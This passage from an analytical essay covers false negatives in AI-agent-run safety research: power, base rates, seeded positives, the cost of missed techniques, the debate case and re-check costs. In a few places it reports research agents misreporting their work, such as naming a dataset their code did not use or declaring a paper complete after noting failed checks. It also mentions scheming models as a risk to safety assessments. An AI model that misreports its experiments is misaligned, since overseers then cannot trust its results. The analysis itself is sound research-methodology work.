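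Whether real correlations are that high depends on the change under test. Prime Intellect found small same-seed variation in the speedrun when comparing a recipe with itself. A new method that alters the shape of the model or the order of the data may use the random numbers quite differently, and then sharing a seed helps little. The agent can check by running a few same-seed pairs and seeing whether the two scores rise and fall together.

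Because power varies so much, an agent that reports a null should also state the smallest effect its test could reliably have detected. Suppose the run-to-run noise on a safety benchmark is three percentage points, again an assumption. With three separate runs on each side, the agent could report that it found no gain but would have detected a six-point gain four times out of five. A reader who would be satisfied with a three-point gain would then know that the question is still open, which "no improvement" alone would not show.

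The result itself can narrow this down. If the two averages in this example are exactly equal, the upper 95% limit on the true gain is about four points, so a gain of six points is very unlikely but a gain of three is still possible.

### Where base rates come from

The formula also needs a base rate. Good figures are scarce, and the published success rates of research systems are the obvious source. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fuller accounts. The system tried to beat the best published methods on three problems: finding which agent caused a team of agents to fail, generating text faster, and detecting text written by AI.

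DeepScientist produced about 5,000 ideas. A language model scored each one from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and how much the system could learn by exploring it, and the system tested the ideas with the highest totals. A coding agent built each chosen idea into the code of the existing best method and ran it, which took about an hour of GPU time per idea. The system tested about 1,100 ideas this way, and 21 of them beat the existing method.

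The system tested 1,100 of the 5,000 AI-generated ideas and found 21 that worked, a success rate of 1.9%. Dividing by all 5,000 gives 0.4%, but that treats the roughly 3,900 untested ideas as failures. The 1.9% figure is closer to what a screening programme needs, though the share of ideas the system found to work may differ from the share that actually work.

The reasons for the failures show how large that difference could be. Human experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had ended early because of implementation errors. Most of the others ran properly but brought no improvement or made things worse. If the sample is representative, about 650 of the 1,079 failures were not real tests of the idea. Without them, 21 of roughly 450 ideas succeeded, or 4.6%. This estimate assumes that the ideas with broken code were as good as the rest. They may have been better or worse,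 since ambitious ideas are probably harder to implement. The estimate also leaves out any working ideas that ran properly but failed because of noise or poor settings.

Some errors would push the estimate the other way. If only 1% of the tests on useless ideas had succeeded by chance, they would account for about 11 of the 21 successes. Weng and colleagues had people inspect all the experimental results, which should catch invented numbers but not chance successes.

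DeepScientist's definition of success was also narrow, because an idea had to beat the best published method. The system also avoided simple combinations of known techniques. A safety technique can be useful without being the best available, for instance if it still works when another fails. A laboratory that counts such techniques as successes will have a higher base rate of success than one that counts only those that beat the best published method, even if both screen the same ideas.

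The success rate also depended on how the ideas were chosen. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each problem, the success rate was effectively zero, compared with 1–3% for the ideas that the system had selected. If none of the 300 random ideas succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so the benefit of selection is hard to measure precisely. Even so, a base rate measured with one way of choosing ideas can't simply be applied to a laboratory that uses another.

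Figures from other systems are no easier to use. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a pilot in which a system generated and tested 100 ideas without human help, and two led to candidate discoveries that passed an internal review. With only two successes, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.2% to 7%. Under the sensitivity and false positive rate assumed above, the formula gives false omission rates of 0.1% and 3.2% at the two ends of that interval.

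Some research systems are built to keep trying until they succeed, which makes their success rates even less informative. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that takes a published paper, proposes an improvement and revises the code for up to 50 rounds, stopping when a version beats the original. If a useless idea had an independent 5% chance of winning by luck in each round, it would pass this stage 92% of the time. Repeated attempts reduce false negatives, but anyone who used the resulting success rate as a base rate would greatly overestimate how many ideas work.

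Outsiders can rarely correct such figures because they would need the records of individual runs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

A laboratory can do better with its own results. The share of directions that its agents report as successes, r, is made up of true and false successes, so r = bs + (1 − b)f. Solving for the base rate gives

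b = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the invented programme, 30 of the 200 directions are reported successes, so r is 15%, and the formula gives the correct base rate, (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 10%. This estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. The laboratory would get a base rate of 18% if it believed f was 5%, and 2% if it believed f was 14%. Even if it knew s and f exactly, chance variation in 200 directions would leave a 95% interval for the base rate from about zero to 20%.

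Checking the reported successes removes most of this difficulty, and laboratories tend to do that anyway. Suppose thorough re-testing confirms 12 of the 30. At a sensitivity of 60%, those 12 are 60% of all the working directions, so there must be about 20 in total and eight among the nulls. In general,

false negatives = confirmed successes × (1 − s) / s

The laboratory needs to know the sensitivity of its agents, but it no longer needs to guess the base rate or the false positive rate.

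### Measuring sensitivity with seeded positives

A power calculation can't supply the chance that a given null is wrong, because it assumes that the agent ran the right experiment. How often an agent does so depends on the agent. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose improvements to two training recipes, then had a model write the code for each proposal and ran it automatically. On one of the two problems, improving a reinforcement learning method for mathematical reasoning, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid result when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas.

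If every failed run counted as a null and the completed tests had 64% power, the sensitivity would be about 54% with the first model and 27% with the second. Both figures are optimistic, because code can finish running without doing what the idea required. Si and colleagues mention promising ideas that their system could not execute.

A more direct approach is to add techniques that the laboratory has already confirmed to work, called seeded positives, to the agents' list of directions and measure what fraction the agents report as nulls. The laboratory describes these techniques in the same style as the other directions and does not tell the agents that it has added them. The fraction shows how often the whole process, including the coding, the choice of settings and the written conclusion, turns a working technique into a null.

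Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built something close to this from an earlier series of records in the nanoGPT speedrun. Each of their 19 tasks gave an agent the training script of one record and asked it to reach the speed of the next. In some versions the agent also received a description of the improvement, as pseudocode, as plain text or as a short paper. The score was the share of the known speedup that the agent recovered:

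recovered share = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

The versions with a description most closely match screening, because the agent is told what to try and has to find out whether it helps. Agents often recovered little of the speedup even with detailed descriptions. The models were from early 2025, so their scores matter less now than the test's design.

Zhao and colleagues reran every human record on their own hardware and confirmed that the improvements still worked there. They also left out a record that was due entirely to a software upgrade, since an agent couldn't have reproduced it by changing the method. A laboratory should likewise confirm that each seeded technique works on its own models and within the agents' budget. Otherwise a null may result from the budget rather than the agents' testing.

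To measure sensitivity, the speedrunning score would have to use the agent's verdict on the idea instead of the fraction of the speedup it recovers. An agent that recovers 40% of a speedup might report a modest success or might report that the idea failed.

Suppose the laboratory hides 20 seeded positives among its directions and the agents report 12 of them as successes. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The lower limit is the sensitivity at which the agents would report 12 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the sensitivity at which they would report 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

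With 12 confirmed successes among the real directions, a sensitivity of 81%, the top of that interval, implies about three false negatives, while 36%, the bottom, implies about 21. The false omission rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 12.5%, and the full uncertainty is larger because the 12 confirmed successes are also a small sample. If the agent found 48 of 80 seeded positives, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to roughly 48% to 71%. Testing the same 20 techniques four times each would not achieve this, because an agent that misunderstands a technique once will probably misunderstand it again.

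*CodeScientist* describes a small check of this kind. A run on 50 ideas, with brief comments from experts, produced six candidate discoveries, and a rerun without the comments found four of them. The apparent sensitivity is 67%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 96%. It isn't clear whether the rerun missed the other two because the comments were missing or because the system's results vary from run to run.

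#### Leakage from training data

An agent may recognise a seeded technique from its training data as one that is supposed to work. It will then treat a bad first result as a bug and keep looking for the cause, but it has no such reason to persist with a new idea. This leakage makes the measured sensitivity too high and the estimated false omission rate too low, so the laboratory trusts its nulls more than it should.

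The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared FIRE-Bench results across levels of task difficulty and the models' training cutoff dates, and found no strong sign of systematic leakage. But FIRE-Bench withholds the method and the conclusion, whereas a seeded positive has to describe the technique, which makes it easier to recognise.

An agent's familiarity with an idea isn't proof of leakage either. Si and colleagues found that models without a search tool proposed several ideas very similar to papers from the previous three months. One was to reward a model for giving varied answers to the same question. The models may have arrived at these ideas independently, since papers that recent are unlikely to have been in their training data.

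The safest seeds are a laboratory's own unpublished successes. If it has too few, it can use results published after the model's training data ended, remove the technique's usual name and block internet access during the test. It can also compare the agents' sensitivity on older and newer techniques. If they find 18 of 20 famous techniques but only 8 of 20 obscure ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of their sensitivity on new directions.

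#### Whether known successes are easier

Even without leakage, techniques already known to work are probably easier to confirm than undiscovered ones. Researchers notice and publish large effects more readily than small ones, and by the time a technique is well established they have usually worked out which settings it needs. Suppose the seeded techniques improve scores by two standard deviations of the noise and the undiscovered ones by only one. With three runs on each side, noise alone would limit sensitivity to 79% for the seeded techniques and 34% for the undiscovered ones. At a base rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, the laboratory would estimate a false omission rate of 2.4% when the true rate was 7.2%.

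Complex ideas are likely to be wrongly rejected most often. Si and colleagues also trained a model to propose ideas, using the test results as its reward, and ideas that followed longer reasoning were consistently less likely to run. They suspect that these ideas were more complex. A failed run earned a reward of zero, and by the end of training on one of the problems, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes. A set of mostly simple seeds would therefore overstate the agents' sensitivity to complex ideas.

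The source of the seeds matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues thoroughly checked the winning methods in Anthropic's study, but agents found those methods, so a test built from them would reveal little about the kind that agents miss. Techniques that human researchers found to work after an agent had rejected them would be much more informative, though few laboratories will have many.

A laboratory can partly correct for effect size by weakening its seeds. It might apply a known safety technique with only a quarter of the usual training data, confirm with many runs that a small benefit remains, and see whether the agents still detect it. Repeating this at several strengths shows how sensitivity falls as the effect gets smaller. The laboratory can then use the sensitivity measured at the smallest gain it cares about instead of an average dominated by easy cases. This doesn't help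 with techniques that are hard to test for other reasons, such as needing an unusual dataset or a second change to the recipe. For those, the laboratory would have to re-test a random sample of its real nulls, which takes many re-tests to find a few errors.

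## What it costs to abandon a safety technique that would have worked

The loss from wrongly rejecting a safety technique depends on how useful it would have been, whether something else can do the same job, how long it takes someone to find the technique again, and whether that happens in time. Some missed techniques would have made little difference, and others are rediscovered within months. A laboratory therefore can't tell how much its wrong rejections matter just from an estimate of how many there are.

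### The parts of the loss

The benefit of a technique is what it adds to the methods a laboratory already has. In Anthropic's study, the best method for reward hacking left only 4% of the gap open, so wrongly rejecting another method would have lost little unless that method was cheaper or worked better elsewhere. On sycophancy, 74% of the gap was still open, so a wrong rejection could have lost much more.

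Wrongly rejecting a technique does almost no harm if a different technique that does the same job exists, or if the laboratory soon finds one. This is hard to judge in advance, because two techniques with similar benchmark scores may fail on different inputs, and a laboratory may want both.

If nothing replaces the abandoned technique, the loss grows until someone rediscovers it. Agents working separately often find the same ideas, as they did in Prime Intellect's speedrun, so another agent may rediscover a technique that one has dropped. This is less likely when the agents share a file of failed directions.

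Wrongly rejecting a safety technique can delay it until after the decision it should have informed. A method for detecting deception in a particular model is most valuable before the laboratory releases that model. If someone rediscovers the method a month after the release, it may help with the next model, but it is too late to inform the decision to release this one.

### A worked estimate

These parts fit into one formula. Let B be the yearly benefit of having the technique, q the chance that a substitute does the job, m the average time until someone rediscovers the technique, H the time until the deadline, and D the extra value of having the technique when the deadline arrives. If rediscovery is equally likely at any moment, the chance that nobody has made it by the deadline is e^(−H/m), and the average delay before the deadline is m(1 − e^(−H/m)). The expected loss is then

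loss = (1 − q) × [B × m(1 − e^(−H/m)) + D × e^(−H/m)]

All values below are assumptions. The dollar figures are what the laboratory would pay to have the technique, so they leave out harm to anyone outside the laboratory. The last column shows the effect of moving each value from its low setting to its high one while the others stay at their middle settings.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Loss if only this value changes |
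|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit (B) | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $260,000 to $980,000 |
| Chance of a substitute (q) | 90% | 70% | 30% | $140,000 to $960,000 |
| Average time to rediscovery (m) | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | $210,000 to $600,000 |
| Time to the deadline (H) | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | $370,000 to $480,000 |
| Value at the deadline (D) | $500,000 | $2 million | $20 million | $240,000 to $2.4 million |
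| **Expected loss** | **$12,000** | **$410,000** | **$12 million** | |

In the middle case, there is a 37% chance that nobody rediscovers the technique within two years, and the average delay before the deadline is 1.26 years. The delay costs about $630,000, and the risk of missing the deadline adds about $740,000. There is a 70% chance that a substitute prevents both losses, so the expected loss is $410,000.

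The high estimate is about a thousand times the low one, so a single figure for "the cost of a false negative" is of little use. Most of the range comes from the technique's value at the deadline and the chance of a substitute. Within these limits, the date of the deadline matters much less. Someone with an hour to work on such an estimate should therefore use it to ask what the laboratory would do without the technique on the day it needs it.

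In the invented programme, 4.7% of null results are wrong, so the expected loss from accepting one is about $19,000 at the middle estimate, $560 at the low estimate and $570,000 at the high estimate. Multiplying the loss by the programme's eight false negatives would be misleading, because the missed directions may be substitutes for one another.

### Debate, an early null that later tests partly overturned

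Research on AI debate shows how an early null result can mislead. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is that a false claim is easier to spot when an equally capable opponent attacks it.

Two early experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story to choose between the two answers. Workers did better when they also saw short quotations chosen by the writers. Adding the arguments did not help further,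 and accuracy was highest with the quotations alone.

The team suspected that the arguments had failed because they didn't respond to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, allowed five minutes for each judgement and kept only the better half of 32 judges. Under the ordinary scoring rules, judges who saw the full debate chose correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for quotations alone, which was not a statistically significant difference.

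Less than two years after the first of these papers, debate produced a large gain on questions from the same dataset. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, reported that human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without any help. Language models acting as judges reached 76% and 48%. The tests differed in several ways:

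| | One round, April 2022 | Two rounds, October 2022 | Khan and colleagues, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued | Hired writers | Hired writers | Language models |
| Judges' access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes | None |
| What judges saw without debate | Story and quotations | Story and quotations | Only the question and answers |
| Effect of debate on human judges | No gain | No significant change | 28 points higher |

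The number of rounds was probably not the main problem, although the team had used it to explain the first null result. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found that judges were equally accurate after one round and after two. The follow-up experiment had therefore changed something that made little difference, while judges could still read the story and the comparison group still had the quotations.

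Those two features probably explain much of the change. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story, but the debaters could show them quotations that a program had checked against the text. The judges without help had neither the story nor the quotations, so part of the 28-point gain may have come from seeing relevant passages, which had already improved accuracy in the first experiment.

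Quotations can't explain all of debate's advantage, though. Khan and colleagues also tested "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer and can quote from the story in the same way. Human judges reached 78% accuracy with consultancy, ten points below debate. But the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so this was a weak comparison. The self-play study used a stronger one, in which the judge read a separate case for each answer. On easier questions this did about as well as debate, at 82.2% against 82.5%, and on harder ones it did worse, at 62.0% against 65.7%. Most of the benefit in that study seems to have come from reading both sides rather than from the exchange between them.

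More recent tests show that debate helps only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model that could see everything judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only the first model, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it. This may explain why debate didn't help, but five pairings are too few to be sure.

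In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) reported experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half the participants in each experiment started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

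The 2022 results may well have been correct for readers who could consult the story and already had the best quotations. They would have become a false negative only if someone had concluded from them that debate does not work in general. Parrish and colleagues wrote in their first paper that the study was not strong evidence against the broader approach. An agent's one-line entry in a list of failed directions would probably omit that caveat.

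Nobody abandoned debate after these null results. Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez worked on the first experiment and also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Even with some of the same people still working on the idea, 22 months passed between the two papers. If everyone had dropped debate, rediscovery would probably have taken longer.

This case can't show how often null results are wrong, because it was chosen in hindsight. Later researchers happened to revisit debate and got a different answer. A wrong null result that nobody revisits never becomes a known example, and people rarely discuss null results that later tests confirmed.

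### What a false positive costs

A false positive costs at least the work of following it up. This estimate also assumes that testing a reported success thoroughly takes $20,000 of staff time and computing. If the follow-up always exposes the error, a false positive costs only that $20,000, and a missed technique in the middle case costs about 20 times as much.

The comparison changes when a false success survives the follow-up and people rely on it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a programme in which AI agents and human researchers study how to make the next generation of agents safe. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

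Even if no agent sabotages the work, such a programme can fail in two ways. The researchers may find no way to make the next model safe and know they have failed, or their assessment may contain errors that nobody notices, so they wrongly believe they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the second failure. Their distinction gives a strong reason to think that a misleading assessment does more harm than a missed technique, though they don't make that comparison themselves. A developer that knows it lacks a technique can postpone the release, restrict what the model may do or keep looking, but one that trusts a technique that doesn't work has no reason to do any of these things.

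This argument holds only if the developer delays release. If competition pushes it to release the model anyway, knowing that it lacks a safety technique does not prevent harm, and the false negative may do as much damage as false confidence would have.

A false negative can also cause false confidence. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects a method for detecting deception. The laboratory then tests its next model with weaker methods, finds no deception and concludes that the model is honest. Wrongly rejecting a detection method is therefore more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a training method whose absence would show up in poor safety scores.

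To add the cost of false confidence to the earlier figures, suppose 5% of false successes survive the follow-up. A false positive then costs, on average, $20,000 plus 5% of the harm done by one that survives. This equals the $410,000 cost of a missed technique when that harm is about $7.8 million. A false belief about one of several overlapping safeguards might do much less harm than that, while one that led to the release of a dangerous model could do far more.

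The 5% may also be too low. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that errors are likely to be correlated across the agents' papers. A follow-up by similar agents, checked by the same reviewers, could therefore miss many of the original errors.

False positives can be the worse error in training too. When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards for another model, approving a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward, as Elasky and colleagues point out. In their experiments, debate was useful mainly because it made judges less likely to approve wrong answers.

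### How medicine prices the two errors

Drug developers face a similar choice, and some researchers have estimated the cost of both errors. *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) models 100 treatments entering phase II, the medium-sized trials used to decide which drugs go on to large confirmatory trials in phase III. It assumes that 25 of the treatments work, that phase II costs $40 million per treatment and phase III costs $163 million, and that each successful treatment returns $2.5 billion. It also assumes that phase II trials typically have 50% power, so half of the working treatments fail there.

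They then compared different designs for phase II:

| Phase II power | Phase II false positive rate | Working treatments that succeed | Working treatments lost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10.1 | 14.9 | $18.6 billion |
| 80% | 5% | 16.2 | 8.8 | $28.5 billion |
| 50% | 1% | 10.1 | 14.9 | $16.2 billion |
| 95% | 20% | 19.2 | 5.8 | $33.1 billion |

Raising statistical power to 80% roughly doubled the cost of phase II trials, but profit rose by about half. Making the test stricter without raising its power lowered profit, because the trials became more expensive and found no more working treatments. The best design accepted four times as many false positives as usual in exchange for missing very few working treatments.

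This lenient design is profitable because phase III catches the extra false positives. In the model, a useless treatment has only a 0.25% chance of passing the confirmatory trials, so a false positive in phase II costs the developer one $163 million phase III programme and almost never reaches patients. Missing a treatment that would have succeeded costs $2.5 billion, about 15 times as much.

The advantage depends on the base rate. When Burt and colleagues assumed that 10% of treatments work instead of 25%, raising power to 80% paid off only if the cost per participant was fairly low. In their central figures, with ten working treatments, higher power produces about 2.4 more successes, worth $6.1 billion, but adds about $4.6 billion in trial costs. If trials cost a third more, the gain disappears. The invented programme has the same 10% base rate, so its laboratory can't assume that a more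 sensitive screen will be worth the extra resources.

These are simulated profits, and they count only the developer's money. Another approach is to count the harm to patients and choose the trial that minimises it. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo do this for new drugs, using a model with the same main parts as the loss from a missed safety technique. If p is the chance that the drug works, the expected cost of a trial is

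cost = (1 − p) × [αNc₁ + nc₁] + p × [βNc₂ + nγNc₂]

Here N is the number of patients with the disease, n is the number of people in each arm of the trial, α is the chance of approving a useless drug and β is the chance of rejecting one that works. The cost per patient is c₁ for taking a useless drug with side effects and c₂ for going without a drug that works. The term nc₁ covers trial participants who receive a useless drug. The last term is the cost of delay, because each extra participant postpones approval of a working drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004, so with 1,000 people in each arm, the delay costs 4% as much as rejecting the drug would.

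The estimates of both costs per patient come from American data on death and disability. On a scale where death is 1, the side effects of medical treatment came to 0.07, pancreatic cancer to 0.71 and prostate cancer to 0.05. The figure for prostate cancer is low because it reflects the treatments that patients already have. The estimate therefore also accounts for substitutes, since missing a new drug does less harm when existing drugs work well.

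Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. Both estimates depend on simplifications, including a single figure for side effects across all drugs.

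The Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator, has issued guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. The blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some disappointment that the first design approach in the guidance still starts from the false positive rate.

A fixed limit on false positives can cause a promising result to be counted as a failure. In the LEAP-002 trial, patients with liver cancer lived for a median of 21.2 months on a two-drug combination and 19 months on one of the drugs alone. The p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the second drug did nothing, was 0.023, which missed the trial's threshold of 0.019. *Beyond the P Value*, a guide to interpreting cancer trials, classes this as a false negative. That is correct only if the combination really does work better, which a single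 borderline trial can't establish.

### When false negatives cost more

The medical models support the common claim that false negatives are worse than false positives, but only when a reliable second test follows the first, enough candidates work, and no good substitute exists. Safety research may not meet these conditions.

The base rate matters more than it seems to when comparing wrong rejections with wrong approvals. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. For pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, which justifies a lenient test. If only 10% of candidate drugs worked, there would be nine useless drugs for every effective one, which would almost cancel the tenfold difference in harm.

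The same thing happens in the invented programme. Suppose the laboratory makes its screen more lenient, raising sensitivity from 60% to 70% and the false positive rate from 10% to 20%. It finds two more working directions, together worth about $820,000 at the middle estimate. It also gets 18 more false successes, which cost $360,000 to follow up. If the follow-up catches every false success, the lenient screen is better by about $460,000.

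If 5% of the false successes survive, the laboratory will on average believe 0.9 more of them than before. The lenient screen is then no longer better once each surviving false success causes about $510,000 of harm. This threshold is far below the $7.8 million at which one error of each kind costs the same, because each extra working direction now comes with nine false successes.

Better follow-up raises this limit. If only 1% of false successes survived it, the lenient screen would be worthwhile as long as each one did less than about $2.6 million of harm. A laboratory could also set the standard based on how it plans to use a technique. It can use a lenient screen for an extra safeguard that it will keep testing after release, but it should demand much stronger evidence for a technique that will support the claim that a model is safe to release.

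## What a re-check costs and what it catches

A laboratory that doubts an agent's null result can spend a few minutes reading its log or pay an expert to spend several days redoing the experiment. Whether the re-check can find the kind of mistake the agent made matters more than how much time or money it takes.

### Model fees, computing and human time

Chen and colleagues report a cost of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. The $4 covers only the fee for using the model, not the GPU that each method occupied for about half an hour or the time of anyone who reads the results. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, or about $6 for each of the roughly 150 methods they tried. An idea from a human researcher could cost up to $1,200 for eight hours' work, before anyone had implemented it.

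The hourly fee is low partly because such agents spend much of their time waiting for training runs. Zimmer and colleagues point out that a waiting agent uses no tokens, the chunks of text that model providers charge for. Agents that work without long pauses cost more. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on repairing or completing scientific simulation software. OpenAI's Astra cost an average of $3.56 per task, or about $23 an hour, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost an average of $7.90, or about $28 an hour.

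The next table estimates the cost of re-checking one null result from a test like Anthropic's. The hours and number of runs are assumptions, and so are the rates of $25 an hour for a busy agent and $3 an hour for a GPU. Human time costs $150 an hour, and each run takes half an hour on one GPU.

| Re-check | Model fees | Computing | Human time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's log | $5 | None | 20 minutes, $50 | $55 |
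| Confirm that the code ran as intended | $10 | 2 runs, $3 | 20 minutes, $50 | $63 |
| Run a known success through the same pipeline | $10 | 6 runs, $9 | 20 minutes, $50 | $69 |
| Add runs | $5 | 16 runs, $24 | 20 minutes, $50 | $79 |
| Retune the method | $20 | 30 runs, $45 | 30 minutes, $75 | $140 |
| Have a different model rebuild the test | $100 | 20 runs, $30 | 2 hours, $300 | $430 |
| Have an expert redo it | $100 | 30 runs, $45 | 24 hours, $3,600 | $3,745 |

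Human time makes up at least half of the total cost in every row, so cutting the time to check a report from 20 minutes to five would save more than using a cheaper model. In larger experiments, the extra runs can cost more than the expert's time. If each run needed eight GPUs for a day, 16 extra runs would cost about $9,200.

### Reading the log and checking the code

Reading the log can uncover crashes, timeouts, missing answers and conclusions that go beyond what was tested. The agent's review of its own work is a good place to start, because agents sometimes record a flaw and then ignore it, as the alarm agent did in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues.

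Reading the logs can also reveal whether an agent stopped too early. *Into the Unknown* describes an agent that set a noise criterion in advance, wrote that its results met it "nowhere" and that another check had failed, and then declared its paper complete. The reviewer concluded that the agent had made real attempts but given up too soon, and that one of its diagnostics didn't isolate the component the agent blamed.

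Careful log reading leaves some failures unexplained. Geng and colleagues had a model-assisted reviewer examine 125 failed attempts by Fable 5.1 and Astra, and 17 remained unresolved after a second look. The reviewer could see the grading records and could often compare the failure with a successful attempt at the same task. In FIRE-Bench, Wang and colleagues gave their reviewing model the original paper and the finding that the agent had missed. A null result on a new safety technique has no known right answer to check it against, so log reading will probably explain fewer failures there.

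A laboratory can have a model read the logs, but it needs to spot-check the model's judgement. Ding and colleagues cite 2025 audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and penalised critical statements.

Someone has to look beyond the written report to confirm that the code ran as intended. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent called SAGE that named one dataset in its paper when its code had used another. In another project, SAGE noticed that supposedly different experimental conditions had produced bit-for-bit identical outputs. The code had never varied the conditions, so the experiment couldn't have detected a difference between them.

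This check can also overturn a null result that appears to reflect a flaw in the method. Zimmer and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of GPU memory and concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The code turned out to be storing a large matrix unnecessarily. After the agent replaced that step, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

Code that runs correctly can still test the wrong thing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran the code behind the first drafts of five AI-written papers and reproduced the reported numbers every time. The main faults were in the interpretation. One paper had tested an adjustment on data that had little for it to correct, so a null result was largely predictable, and rerunning the code would only have reproduced it.

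### Known successes, extra runs and retuning

A re-check can use the same pipeline to test a technique that is already known to work. This can expose a broken evaluator, an insensitive benchmark or a training budget too small for any method to succeed. Geng and colleagues built this into their tasks by accepting a repair task only if a known correct solution passed the checks and the defective code failed them.

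This control tests the equipment, so the laboratory doesn't need to hide it from the agent, as it would a seeded positive, which measures how well the agents test ideas. The control doesn't expose bugs in the new method's own code, because the known technique doesn't use that code. Its effect should be about as large as the gain the laboratory is looking for, because a control that improves scores by 40 points would pass even on a benchmark too noisy to detect a five-point improvement.

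Adding runs corrects only for noise. Bugs, poor data and unsuitable settings are the same in every run.

The reason for the rejection also determines whether extra runs are useful. In Anthropic's study, the evaluator disqualified a method if its 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the untrained model's. Chen and colleagues estimate that disqualification requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. If the choice of questions were the only source of noise, a harmless method would fail one of the three tests less than 1% of the time. More runs would therefore rarely reverse a disqualification, but a weaker version of the method might pass.

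Retuning can find such a version, or a stronger one if the original training barely changed the model. The best human idea for reducing deception in Anthropic's study included plans for both cases. If training hardly reduced the model's contradictions, the researcher would continue training at a higher learning rate, because a change that is too small "scores zero just like a broken one". If the model lost general ability, the researcher would shrink the change to its weights and test again.

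A longer time limit helps some agents much more than others. In ScienceIDE, Astra's success rate rose by only two percentage points between the 20th and 60th minutes, while Qwen3.8 Max's rose by 30. A longer run is therefore more likely to help an agent that ran out of time than one that stopped before the limit.

Every new setting is another chance for a useless method to appear to work by luck, so the laboratory needs to test the best setting again on fresh runs. It should also give the baseline the same amount of tuning. Retuning reuses the original data and code, so it won't correct a mistake in either.

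### Rebuilding the experiment

A different model that writes the test from scratch can avoid the first agent's bugs and misunderstandings. It should receive a description of the idea but not the first agent's code or verdict, since it might copy a mistake from them. But if both models receive the same benchmark and the same poor instructions, they may both miss the effect.

A null result from the rebuilt test may only mean that the second model failed to build it properly. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies centred on language models, in which none of those with runnable code reproduced fully. They also cite a benchmark on which leading agents couldn't reproduce language modelling research. Both results date from 2025, and newer models are probably better at this, but a rebuilt test still needs its own control.

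An expert can question the whole design, including the dataset, the benchmark and whether the experiment tests the idea at all. An expert re-check is the only one in the table likely to catch a mistake shared by all the available models. Expert work isn't a perfect standard, since researchers in Anthropic's study had ideas that scored zero. An expert who makes only one attempt may just add a second null result, so the budget should allow for revisions.

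### Why repeats find less than expected

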